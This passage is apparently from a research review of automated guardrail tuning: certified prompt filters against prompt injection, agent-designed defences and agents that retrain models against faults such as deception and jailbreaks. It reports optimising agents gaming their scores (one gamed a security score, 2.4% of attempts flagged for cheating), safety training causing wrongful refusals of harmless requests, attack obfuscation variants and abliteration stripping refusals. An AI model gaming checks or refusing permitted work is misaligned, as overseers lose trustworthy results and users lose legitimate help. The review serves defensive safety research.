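It seems more likely that the classifier is reacting to the question, because a jailbreak prompt contains so much alarming text that the exchange looks harmful even when the reply is "I can't help with that". If the shared classifier uses the same cut-off of 0.5 for grading as for filtering, every reply that it let through automatically counts as safe, and the 90% must be exchanges in which the user received a refusal. This is an inference, because Abdulkadir does not give the cut-off used for grading, but reading a few dozen of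 the replies would settle it. If it is right, the study provides almost no information about how many jailbreaks worked. In the formula for a judge's errors given earlier, *s* and *f* are nearly equal for these prompts, so the measured rate barely changes when the true rate does.

By the same reasoning, the mild filter would have refused about two in five harmless requests, since the classifier flagged 42% of the replies to them when there was no filter. The score has no term for wrongful refusals, so it counts the fall in the flagged share from 42% to 22% as an improvement.

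Abdulkadir lists the shared classifier, small samples and hand-picked weights among the study's limitations, and suggests that a real deployment should treat attack rates and helpfulness as separate objectives. Adding a second judge and counting wrongful refusals would have fixed most of the study's problems with little extra effort.

d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, did add a measure against useless refusals. They searched over technical settings, such as how random the model's choice of words is, and three one-line safety instructions. The protected model was Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small model that gave harmful replies to a set of harmful requests 46.7% of the time. Their genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the better candidates, ran for 15 generations of 20 candidates. It minimised harmful replies and maximised relevance, which a program estimated from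 the similarity between reply and request. Both improved, with large effects.

In all the best candidates, the setting that mattered most had values that encourage the model to repeat itself, which is a reason for caution. The judge counts a reply as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant and useful. A reply that keeps repeating the words of the request might well be similar to it but useless, and so do well on both measures. d'Aloisio and colleagues do not report such replies, and the example they print shows the tuned model offering a sensible alternative. But they ran each search on one harmful prompt and tested the result on that same prompt, used only two prompts in all, and did not test legitimate requests. They describe the evaluation as preliminary, which seems fair.

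### Prompts with a certified miss rate

Jawad and colleagues give a statistical guarantee that the chosen prompt will stay within their hard limit *α* on missed attacks for future requests of the same kind. Under this guarantee, if a developer repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh labelled examples, at least a share 1 − *δ* of the runs would end either with a prompt whose true miss rate is at most *α* or with no prompt at all. In the experiments *δ* was 0.10, so up to one run in ten may break the limit.

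Such a guarantee has to allow for the luck involved in picking the best of many candidates. A simple bound shows what this costs. For one prompt tested on *n* attacks, the probability that the measured miss rate understates the true one by more than *t* is at most e^(−2*nt*²). For *K* prompts, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most *K* times as large. Setting that product equal to the acceptable failure probability *d* and solving for *t* gives the safety margin:

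*t* = √(ln(*K*/*d*) / (2*n*))

With 1,000 attacks and *d* = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for one prompt, 5.9 for the best of 50 and 7.4 for the best of 2,500. A developer whose limit is 10% could accept a single prompt that missed up to 6.1% of the test attacks, but a prompt chosen from 50 could miss at most 4.1%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labelled attacks.

For missed attacks, Jawad and colleagues use a tighter calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the highest true miss rate that would produce so few misses with at least a chosen probability. With *N* candidates, they set that probability to *δ*/*N*, the standard Bonferroni correction. BIPIA, their largest prompt-injection set, has 903 attacks for certification. If the bound may not exceed 10%, a single prompt can miss up to 78 of these and pass, while each of 20 candidates can miss no more than 67.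 On Deepset, which has 149 attacks, the allowance falls from nine misses to five.

They use the simpler kind of bound for legitimate requests, where the promise is much looser. It is that the chosen prompt passes nearly as many as the best certified one, within a margin of

√(2 ln(2*N*/*δ*ᵤ) / *b*)

where *b* is the number of legitimate examples and *δ*ᵤ the extra failure probability the developer accepts for this promise. With 20 candidates and *δ*ᵤ = 0.10, the margin comes to nearly 12 points on BIPIA and 22 on Deepset. So the developer gets a fairly firm assurance about missed attacks and only a rough one about convenience.

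The simpler of their two methods, CPS, separates the search from the certification. It draws 20 random samples from the training data and runs a prompt optimiser, GEPA, on each to produce 20 candidate prompts. GEPA uses a language model to analyse a prompt's failures and rewrite it, and keeps a pool of candidates with different strengths. CPS then uses the certification set for the first time. It discards every prompt whose bound exceeds *α* and picks the remaining one that passes the most legitimate requests. If none remains, CPS returns no prompt, because it cannot go back and write a better one.

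CRISP can. It uses the certification results to guide further rewriting, which would normally spoil the certification set. To limit what the optimiser learns about those examples, CRISP uses an existing technique called Guess-and-Check:

1. The procedure computes an upper bound on the miss rate from the training data. If this exceeds *α*, it rejects the prompt without opening the certification set.
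2. Otherwise it computes the same kind of bound from the certification attacks. If the training bound is the higher of the two, the optimiser receives the training bound, and so learns only that the check succeeded.
3. If the training bound is not higher, the optimiser receives a rounded version of the certification result, and the procedure charges this to a limited budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

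The proof relies on these answers revealing little. For fixed training data and fixed random choices, a developer could in principle list every prompt that CRISP would write after every possible sequence of answers before opening the certification set. The procedure spreads the failure probability *δ* over the whole list, and the certification data determine only which of the listed prompts the search produces. The procedure does not use the legitimate certification examples until the final choice.

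The attacks in BIPIA hide instructions inside documents that the protected model has to read. The table below shows how the filters performed on separate test data. Each cell gives the share of attacks missed, then the share of legitimate documents passed.

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini as filter | GPT-5.4 mini as filter |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 60% / 90% | 38% / 93% |
| GEPA | 33% / 90% | 40% / 95% |
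| MIPROv2 | 37% / 88% | 21% / 88% |
| ProTeGi | 19% / 80% | 15% / 78% |
| CPS, limit 10% | 6% / 84% | none certified |
| CRISP, limit 10% | 2% / 58% | 1% / 78% |
| CPS, limit 20% | 12% / 86% | none certified |
| CRISP, limit 20% | 11% / 86% | 14% / 85% |
| CPS, limit 30% | 25% / 88% | 17% / 86% |
| CRISP, limit 30% | 20% / 86% | 18% / 89% |

GEPA, MIPROv2 and ProTeGi are general prompt optimisers that maximise average accuracy. With GPT-5.4 mini, GEPA produced a prompt that passed two percentage points more of the legitimate documents than the starting prompt but missed slightly more attacks. GEPA worked as designed, but a developer worried about attacks would want it to maximise something other than average accuracy. With a limit of 20%, CRISP cut missed attacks from 60% to 11% on the older filter model, while passing four points fewer of the legitimate documents. This is probably the clearest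 evidence from these experiments that automatically rewriting a filter's instructions can improve the filter, because the figures include results for the starting prompt and come from examples that the search never used.

Across both prompt-injection datasets, CRISP certified a prompt in all twelve settings and CPS in eight. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test data. With GPT-4o mini and a limit of 10%, however, CRISP's prompt blocked 42% of legitimate documents, while CPS's blocked 16% and also kept to the limit. On two further tasks, where the filter checks replies for leaked system prompts or private data, ordinary optimisers, which provide no certificate, did as well as CRISP or better. MIPROv2, for example, missed 6% of system-prompt leaks and passed 65% of legitimate replies, compared with 8% and 60% for CRISP.

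The search was short. In one run on BIPIA with a limit of 20%, the starting prompt failed certification. The first rewrite passed but let through only half of the legitimate documents. After ten rounds and 19 rewrites, that share had risen to 83%, and another 60 rewrites did not change it.

PIGuard, a public classifier trained for this task, missed 15% of the BIPIA attacks and passed 86% of the legitimate documents. CRISP with GPT-4o mini missed 11% of the attacks and passed the same share of legitimate documents, but with 294 test attacks the difference could easily be due to chance. An instructed filter needs no retraining for a new policy, but rerunning the search still requires labelled examples, and Jawad and colleagues reserve 60% of theirs for certification.

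### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee assumes that future requests come from the same source as the certification examples and that the filter always gives the same answer to the same input. A new mix of attacks, a different group of users or a new version of the filter model can each invalidate it. Jawad and colleagues split each dataset at random, so their certification and test examples did come from the same source. Across 50 random splits of BIPIA, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 cases with a 20% limit on the miss rate and in all 50 with a 30% limit. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test data, and the average miss rates were 9% and 15%. These results confirm that the mathematics works and suggest that the method is cautious, which leads the filter to block more legitimate requests than necessary. They can't show how the prompts would perform on live traffic.

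The guarantee does not cover an attacker who tries repeatedly. Jawad and colleagues tested this separately by giving an attacker up to 100 variants of each of 30 BIPIA attacks, disguised with scrambled letters, odd capitals, harmless padding and similar changes. An attack counted as successful if the filter passed at least one variant. 80% of the attacks had succeeded after 40 variants against the MIPROv2 prompt and after 100 against the GEPA prompt. The CRISP prompt with a limit of 10% kept the success rate to 7% or less.

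The gap is large, but 7% of 30 attacks is only two attacks. The filter in this test was GPT-4o mini, and in the main results CRISP's prompt for that model and limit blocked 42% of legitimate documents, so some of its resistance probably comes from blocking so much overall. The attacker also used a fixed set of variants and did not adjust to the filter's decisions, so a more persistent attacker might succeed more often.

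### An agent that rewrites filters for other agents

In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) had an agent do the rewriting. Their system at Oracle protects AI agents that use tools and exchange messages. It includes three filters, each a Gemma 4 model with its own instructions. One checks the user's message for malicious instructions, another checks tool output for them, and the third looks for actions the user did not ask for.

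The optimising agent worked from a specification file that fixed the goal, the data and the parts it could change. In each round it looked for a weakness in the earlier failures and made a revision aimed at it. It could not alter the evaluation code or the calculation of the score. Its target was balanced accuracy,

(share of attacks caught + share of legitimate events passed) / 2

subject to a false-positive rate of at most 1%. Unlike overall accuracy, this average is not distorted when attacks are rare. The limit on false positives rules out refusing everything, which Abdulkadir's score did not.

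The 2,200 development samples came from five public datasets, and Kachuee and colleagues used six other benchmarks for the final evaluation. This is a harder and more informative test than randomly splitting one dataset, because a rule that only fits the development questions is unlikely to work on other benchmarks. The 1% limit is imprecise with so few samples. If half of them were legitimate and were divided equally among the three filters, each filter had fewer than 370 legitimate samples and could make at most three errors on them.

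With GPT-5.6-Terra as the protected model, attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time without protection, 7.8% with the three filters alone and 4.8% with the whole system. The protected agent's success rate on legitimate tasks stayed within the margin of error of the unprotected agent's. These are good results for the filters, but they show little about the effect of the optimisation. The published comparisons switch whole components on and off, and none compares the final prompts with the ones the agent started from, so the rewriting could account for most of the improvement or almost none of it. Outsiders can't easily find out, because Kachuee and colleagues withhold the exact prompts to prevent attackers from studying them.

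A smaller trial, *Hidden in Memory* (2026), tests a prompt optimiser's output directly, but on few cases. It studies attacks in which a document tricks an agent into saving false information to its long-term memory, where it can influence later conversations. One defence is a safety passage written by the optimiser GEPA, with a penalty for length above 1,200 characters. The final test used 100 attacks from an attacker that knew about the defence and had played no part in the optimisation. One per cent succeeded against GPT-5.4 and 38% against Kimi K2.5. GEPA had tuned the passage on Kimi K2.5 itself and on a smaller relative of GPT-5.4, so tuning on a model evidently did not guarantee a good result for that model. Both models still saved information in all 60 cases where the user directly asked them to, though that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%.

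### Searching over policy and code together

A model may not follow its instructions, so *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also has its optimiser write program code that checks each action an agent proposes and can block it independently of the model. An AI designer proposes a written policy and the code to enforce it, and test software runs them on harmless tasks and attacks. Another AI component then sorts the failures into patterns to guide the next attempt.

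Li and colleagues anticipated two ways the search could raise its score for the wrong reasons. A design can look safe by refusing everything, so they measure success on harmless tasks separately from attack success, and the designer sees both. A design can also rely on incidental details of the test, such as a file name that appears in many of the attacks. Repeating the same tasks would not expose this, because the file name would be the same in every run. They therefore have a separate AI reviewer read each design before testing. The reviewer is told what the application is for but never sees the test tasks. It considers whether an attacker could get round each rule by renaming a file or rewording an instruction, and sends back designs that depend on such details.

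To save money, a design first faces a short mixed test, and the software drops it early only if it is clearly worse than having no defence. Across 15 pairings of a model with a type of application, each with its own search, the results on held-out tasks were:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeed | Indirect attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | 40.4% | 83.1% |
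| Progent, a fixed defence | 14.7% | 6.3% | 56.4% |
| Tuned design | 12.6% | 7.4% | 79.8% |

In a direct attack the user makes the harmful request, and in an indirect one it is hidden in material the agent reads. Progent stops about as many attacks as the tuned designs, but it loses nearly 27 points on harmless tasks, while they lose about three. Some of this advantage may come from tuning, because Li and colleagues used each rival defence unchanged for every model and application, though that fits their argument that the right defence depends on the deployment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed only a light policy and two checks to stop every held-out attack in one application, while the less resistant GLM-5 needed more rules in code. A design for financial tools had to track past transactions, since a series of permitted trades can add up to market manipulation.

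The designs also held up moderately well against an attacker that revised its approach after each failure. With 16 attempts per task, it succeeded less than 18% of the time on one benchmark. The repeated attacks on ordinary optimised prompts described above succeeded far more often, though the tasks and attackers differ too much for a direct comparison.

Two related systems further restrict the optimiser. In *VEPA* (2026), a language model may edit a formal policy only through a fixed set of operations, and ordinary software rejects any version that is malformed or contradicts itself. These checks can show that a policy is consistent, but not that it forbids the right things. The search keeps a pool of policies that trade off fixing recent failures against preserving what already worked. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which tunes the software around coding agents so that they write secure code,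 restores the scoring files after every step in case the optimiser has edited them. One variant still reached a perfect security score on the tasks used in the search by gaming the scoring. The study therefore relies on tasks that the optimiser never saw, where its chosen design scored 86.7 on familiar kinds of problem and 66.7 on unfamiliar ones.

### What happens to measures outside the score

Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for a better activation probe for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The search lowered the weighted test error from 3.53% to 2.53%, about half of the way to the best result that Kramár and colleagues think possible. Two probes that people designed for the same task reached 2.50% and 2.64%. The three results are too close to rank, so the search matched the human designers.

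Most of the gain came from very long inputs. The starting probe missed 88% of attacks hidden in long stretches of code, and the final one missed 5%. However, Kramár and colleagues had left known jailbreaks and false alarms on long harmless inputs out of the score that AlphaEvolve optimised, and results on both got worse. Missed jailbreaks rose from 2.4% to 11.3%, and an earlier version from the same search missed 42% of them. False alarms on long harmless inputs rose from zero to 1.7%. This decline is what one would expect when an optimiser's score does not penalise it, but one search cannot prove that the omission was the cause, and the probes also ended up with different thresholds.

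The scored measures also improved less on the test data than during the search. Kramár and colleagues attribute a large early jump in the score mainly to luck, since the performance of a given probe design varies with the random numbers that start its training. They reduced the problem by training each candidate several times before scoring it. They also recommend starting with a small search, comparing its results on measures outside the score, and fixing the evaluation before running a larger one. In their experience this preparation takes considerable work, so automating the search shifted much of the human effort to building a score that stayed reliable when the search optimised it.

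## Experiments in which AI agents retrain the protected model

Retraining a model makes it refuse more harmful requests even when no filter is present, whereas a filter leaves the model itself as likely to comply with them as before. An AI agent can do nearly all of the retraining work.

### What retraining offers and what it costs

Filters need their own processors, which cost money, and they delay every request. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites delays of between 4 and 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different filter models. Filters also examine only requests and replies, which the attacker sees too. The paper proposes activation probes as a remedy, but retraining also avoids the added expense and delay. Developers of open models have another reason to retrain, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Trained refusals are part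 of the weights and remain unless someone trains them out.

*SHIELD* (2025), by contrast, argues for an external classifier, which costs a few cents per 1,000 requests and which a developer can update without changing the model. Searching over weights is also slow, because each candidate needs its own training run.

Retraining can also make the model refuse harmless requests. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three open models on 20,000 ordinary exchanges and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts. But refusals of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, rose above 20%. Lu and colleagues explain this with an approximate rule for what happens when a model learns to refuse a prompt *x*:

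Δ*P*(refuse | *x*′) ∝ *K*(*x*′, *x*)

The left side is the change in the probability of refusing some other prompt *x*′. *K* measures how strongly a training step on *x* shifts the model's output for *x*′. *K* stayed high between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes throughout training, so teaching the model to refuse the harmful prompts also taught it to refuse the look-alikes. Lu and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model to represent the two groups differently before teaching it to refuse.

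*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits a typical safety reply into a refusal statement and the reason for it, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals. Safety training can also weaken a model's other abilities. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several studies of this "safety tax", including one in which safety training disrupted a model's reasoning.

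An agent that retrains a model therefore has to watch wrongful refusals and general ability as well as harmful replies.

### A3: from one bad reply to a retrained model

The A3 system of Zhang and colleagues tracks all three. It forms its first hypothesis from a single bad reply. Each later hypothesis changes at most two features of an earlier one. The agent that writes it can see how often each previous kind of request caused a failure or a wrongful refusal. Each of the ten rounds produced five or six hypotheses, with 40 requests per hypothesis, half of them harmless, or roughly 2,000 to 2,400 requests for each fault.

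The harmless requests are close counterparts of the harmful ones. For example, in the harmful requests for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users too readily, the user rejects a correct answer and the model should stand by it. In the harmless counterparts, the user rightly objects to a wrong answer, so a model that never changes its mind fails these even though it handles the harmful requests correctly. Zhang and colleagues also worked on political neutrality and on "nesting" jailbreaks, which combine several simple tricks in one request.

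A second agent then retrains the model up to 30 times. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, called a low-rank adapter or LoRA. To protect the model's other abilities, it adds ordinary requests to the training data, paired with answers the model wrote before the retraining. The retrained model may have a failure rate of at most 5% and a loss of general ability of at most 1%.

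The main protected model was Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct. On the kinds of sycophancy request that Zhang and colleagues kept out of training, the retrained model failed 5.3% of the time, just above the target, and was wrongly defensive 1.1% of the time. With a prompt-only version of A3, which chose 20 examples to place before each request, the model failed 35% of the time and was wrongly defensive 2.3% of the time. The prompt optimiser GEPA did better than this version of A3 on sycophancy but worse in other settings. Both prompt-only methods were less effective than retraining, though they are cheaper and easier to reverse.

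Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler method on nesting jailbreaks. They generated ten times as many requests as they needed, kept the tenth that drew the worst replies, rewrote those replies and trained the model on them once. The resulting model failed on 19% of familiar kinds of request and 12.7% of unfamiliar ones. The researchers attribute A3's advantage to its ability to adapt both the requests and the training mix. That is plausible, but A3 also had 30 attempts at finding good settings, which may explain part of its advantage.

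Outside benchmarks give a less flattering picture than A3's own tests:

| Test | Original Qwen | After A3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 68.0% | 42.0% |
| Political neutrality (higher is better) | 45.7% | 70.4% |

These large improvements on questions that A3 did not write are good evidence that the retraining changed more than the model's replies to A3's own style of request. The gap between 42% and 5.3% still suggests that a holdout set from the optimiser's own generator is easier than one from elsewhere, although the two tests define sycophancy differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues report no outside result for jailbreaks, the fault closest to what guardrails are usually meant to prevent.

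Scores for general ability barely changed. The retrained models scored 52.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, compared with 52.9% before retraining. But each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the test is too imprecise to show whether a model has lost more than 1%.

Llama-3.1-8B Instruct was harder to fix. With the settings hand-picked for Qwen, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this drop by making 85% of the training mix ordinary material, but it then cut the sycophancy failure rate by only a little over 2% and the false-positive rate by about 6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing safety examples into a model's general training instead of adding them afterwards, which is sensible for companies that train their own models but of little use to people who download finished ones.

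### Ten faults and five agents at a time

A3 wrote its own test questions and used one training method, whereas Chen and colleagues scored their agents on public benchmarks and let them choose the training method as well as the data. Before each search, four agents surveyed earlier research. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the same fault in parallel, for up to 48 hours or until progress stopped. After each attempt, an agent posted its code and score to a shared forum, where the others could copy and extend the work.

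The score was the geometric mean of the gains on three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any one gain is zero. If two gains are 0.9 and the third is 0.1, the score is 0.43. Raising the third gain to 0.2 lifts the score to 0.55, while raising one of the others to a perfect 1.0 lifts it only to 0.45. An agent therefore benefits most from working on the benchmark where its method does worst, which makes it harder to raise the score by exploiting the quirks of a single benchmark.

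Several other measures guard against gaming:

- Agents know which benchmarks count but never see the questions. They submit a trained model, and a separate evaluator returns only summary figures.
- The questions of a further, hidden benchmark sit under a user account that the agents' account has no permission to read.
- A monitoring model reads the code before training. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data, copies replies from the agent or another frontier model, or has a larger model generate data. Any later edit to the code cancels the approval.
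- A second monitor checks that the short paper each agent writes before training matches the code.

The benchmarks are public, so Opus 4.8 may have seen some of the questions in training, and file permissions cannot remove that knowledge. This is one reason to have a monitor look for imitations of the questions in the code. A later check of the agents' records flagged 2.4% of attempts for cheating, and none of those attempts became a reported result.

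### What the agents achieved

The August version of the study by Chen and colleagues gives the best result for each fault. They repeated the method on a second, larger model, and the last column shows how much larger it was.

| Fault | Protected model | Gap to a perfect score closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal) | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | 2× |
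| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | 2× |

The percentage of the gap closed measures improvement from the model's starting point, not the share of jailbreaks it resists. If a model resisted 40% of jailbreaks at first, closing 67% of the gap would raise that to about 80%. The rows are hard to compare because each fault has its own benchmarks and starting point.

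For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held when Chen and colleagues applied the chosen methods to larger models. In several cases the larger model came from a different family, which makes it less likely that the method relied on a peculiarity of the small one. The larger models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

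They then audited the models with Petri. To test for jailbreaks, for example, a Claude model played the user and invented a new way to disguise a harmful request. The same model then graded the outcome from 1 to 10, where lower scores were safer. The retrained models did better than the originals on almost every fault and at almost every conversation length.

For two faults, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard, which shows how well the score that the agents climbed predicts a measure they never saw:

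| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard achieved nearly all of the improvement in audit score. Higher-ranked methods had better benchmark scores but almost the same audit scores. This resembles the flattening before the decline in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, though there is no clear decline here, and four methods per fault are too few to distinguish a plateau from slow progress. The deception method near the bottom had a slightly positive benchmark score but made the model worse than no training, so a small benchmark gain is weak evidence that a model is safer.

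Retraining also made the models worse at following precise instructions. Scores on IFEval, which tests this skill, fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. The evaluator rejected a model only when its score was clearly below the original's, which with 200 questions meant a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. This check would have caught a collapse, but it passed models with losses that many users would notice.

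Most agents relied on published techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents in *AutoSFT* spent most of their effort revising training examples, but an experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that the training method can matter more. When agents could use only plain imitation of example replies, the best sycophancy result was 6.0% of the gap, however freely they could write data. The best result rose to 18.7% when they could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and to 26.4% when they could use any method. These are single runs on one small model, but A3 relied on plain imitation, and a wider choice of methods might have improved its results.

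### Why one benchmark was not enough

Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others that the team had not optimised against. The method had overfitted to the form of one test, and almost none of its improvement generalised to other prompt injection tests.

A larger experiment of the same kind used jailbreaks, with three teams of eight agents and a different benchmark for each team. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap in the three teams, each measured on the team's own benchmark. On benchmarks a team had not seen, its winner's average change was within 0.03 of zero on a 0-to-1 scale.

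Blanket refusal also scored well on one benchmark, HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Methods that broke the limit on wrongful refusals closed 80.1% of the gap on it, while methods that stayed within the limit closed only 28.6%. In the worst case, the model answered 6% of harmless requests, against a required minimum of 58%. Without that limit, an agent would have had a strong incentive to choose such a model.

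It is unclear how many benchmarks are enough, because the comparison was between one and several. Chen and colleagues found that generalisation varied by benchmark and was hard to predict, so they recommend using as many as possible. A developer following this advice would need to build several independent tests of each fault before starting the search, which takes expert time even though the search itself doesn't.

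### How far refusals limited the gains

Fixing one fault can make another worse, so Chen and colleagues also ran two searches, each a week long, that scored methods on ten kinds of harm together. The protected models were much larger, at 32 and 72 billion parameters, and twelve agents worked on each. The score was the share of harms that improved, multiplied by the geometric mean of the gains on those harms. A method that closed half the gap on one harm and did nothing for the other nine would score 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%.

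The software rejected any model that wrote gibberish, showed more awareness of being tested, became significantly worse on any of the ten harms or refused measurably more harmless requests. Excessive refusal was involved in 69 of the 73 rejections on the 32-billion-parameter model and 84 of the 90 on the 72-billion-parameter model. In the smaller search, the best accepted model scored 21.6% and the best rejected one scored 48.0%.

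| Harm (32-billion model) | Gap closed, best accepted | Gap closed, best rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Practical help with causing harm | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| Self-harm | 13.3% | 57.8% |
| Harassment or hate | 32.5% | 88.3% |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |

The first row, practical help with causing harm, matters most for an ordinary guardrail, and the accepted model improved little on it. This category also got worse most often, in 135 of the 340 models scored. The agents could fix all ten problems together, but the larger gains came with more refusals.

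However, the limit allowed no measurable rise in wrongful refusals. The rejected model averaged 1.87 on a scale from 1 (no unjustified refusal) to 10 (refusing an outright harmless request). A developer might accept that model for a teenagers' chatbot, but probably not for a tool for security researchers.

### Comparing the agents with human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose training methods for seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal. For all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the researchers' best, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

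Anthropic's example of this result is deception. The best method from each agent run closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20%. The agents' lead over the best human proposal on deception was only about 20%.

Unlike the researchers, the agents could also see that a method had missed a benchmark and fix the problem on the next attempt. Each researcher submitted one written proposal for other people to implement, and it scored zero if any benchmark didn't improve. For three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the ability checks scored above zero, which probably reflects the scoring rule and the lack of a second try as much as the quality of the ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison of agents and researchers either. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks,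 agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find.

The costs support that view. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, at $4 per agent-hour, excluding training hardware. One human idea that took all eight hours cost $1,200.

A second experiment tested whether human ideas make good starting points. Thirty searches began from a researcher's proposal and thirty from the agents' own choice, and the two groups reached similar scores. All sixty had access to the same survey of published research, so the agents still depended heavily on human work. The experiment shows only that adding one more human idea to that survey made little difference.

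### A weaker model retrains a stronger one

In the experiments above, a strong model corrected weaker ones. AI companies hope to eventually use a current model to align its more capable successor. As an early test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a combined capability index (158 against 156). Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

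The two figures are close, but they don't measure the same thing. Petri was an independent check in the main experiments, but here Sonnet 5 optimised directly against Petri, which then supplied the final figure. The 65% is also the best of many noisy scores. As *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues, a test is less informative about a model once it has helped to shape that model, and no test in this case had been kept out of the optimisation. A fresh audit of a different kind would have made the result much more convincing.

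The early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some training on alignment-related examples, so Sonnet 5 was building on earlier work. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure, but that procedure has to prepare the model for far more than the ten faults measured here. Chen and colleagues warn that the result does not apply directly to overall alignment. The experiment shows that a slightly weaker model can find useful training data for a stronger one when a good automatic test is available.

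### Whether the changes last

Companies usually continue training a model after correcting a fault, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Evidence from other methods is encouraging. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained four models to act more safely as agents and then trained them again to be more helpful. After the second round, 84% of the safety improvement remained, although the initial hypothesis was that most of it would be lost. Anthropic likewise reports that improvements from training on AI-written documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. The half-hour corrections by Chen and colleagues' agents may be more or less durable than these, and a test would be fairly cheap.

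Some people deliberately edit an open model's weights so that it largely stops refusing requests, using a method called "abliteration", and publish the resulting models for anyone to download.

### Restoring refusals in twelve hours

In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave an agent an abliterated version of Google's Gemma 4 12B to repair. The agent ran on GPT 6.1 Sol and had one graphics processor and 12 hours. It wrote example conversations, trained a new adapter on them for each candidate, and could test candidates repeatedly on 338 development questions. Another 337 questions were held out. Both sets came from two public collections, XSTest and StrongREJECT, excluding the biological and medical questions.

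The score had five parts: avoiding harmful help, avoiding refusals of harmless requests, giving a valid reason when declining, helping as far as the rules allow, and choosing the right kind of response. In one training example, a user wants to tell a client that a repair is finished although nobody has started it. The model declines to write the lie and offers an honest update instead.

Skye and Eam also set limits that no score could override. Compared with the abliterated model, a candidate could not give more harmful help, raise refusals of harmless requests by more than five percentage points, or produce more harmful content on a chosen group of questions. The agent selected its candidate number 53, which it had trained on 1,098 different conversations. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, graded each holdout answer three times:

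| Holdout result | Official Gemma | Abliterated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of harmful help | 26 of 663 (3.9%) | 470 of 663 (70.9%) | 1 of 663 (0.2%) |
| Judgments of wrongful refusal | 8 of 348 (2.3%) | 0 of 348 (0%) | 25 of 348 (7.2%) |
| Combined score | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |

Harmful help nearly disappeared, but wrongful refusals rose by 7.2 points, exceeding the five-point limit that the candidate had met on the development questions. The combined score did not reveal this because it was the highest of the three.

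The 663 judgments on harmful questions cover only 221 questions, and the 348 on harmless questions cover 116, because the judge graded each answer three times. Repeated grading reduces the judge's random errors but does not add questions. With 116 questions, a measured rate of 7.2% is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 13%, so the candidate may or may not exceed the limit in general. Luck on the development questions could explain why it passed there and failed on the holdout set. The true rate of harmful help on questions of this kind could be as high as about 2%, still far below 70.9%.

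Most of the improvement undid the effect of the abliteration. The official Gemma gave harmful help in only 3.9% of judgments, even though Google had not tuned it to this test. Restoring refusals may also be easier than teaching them to a model that never had them.

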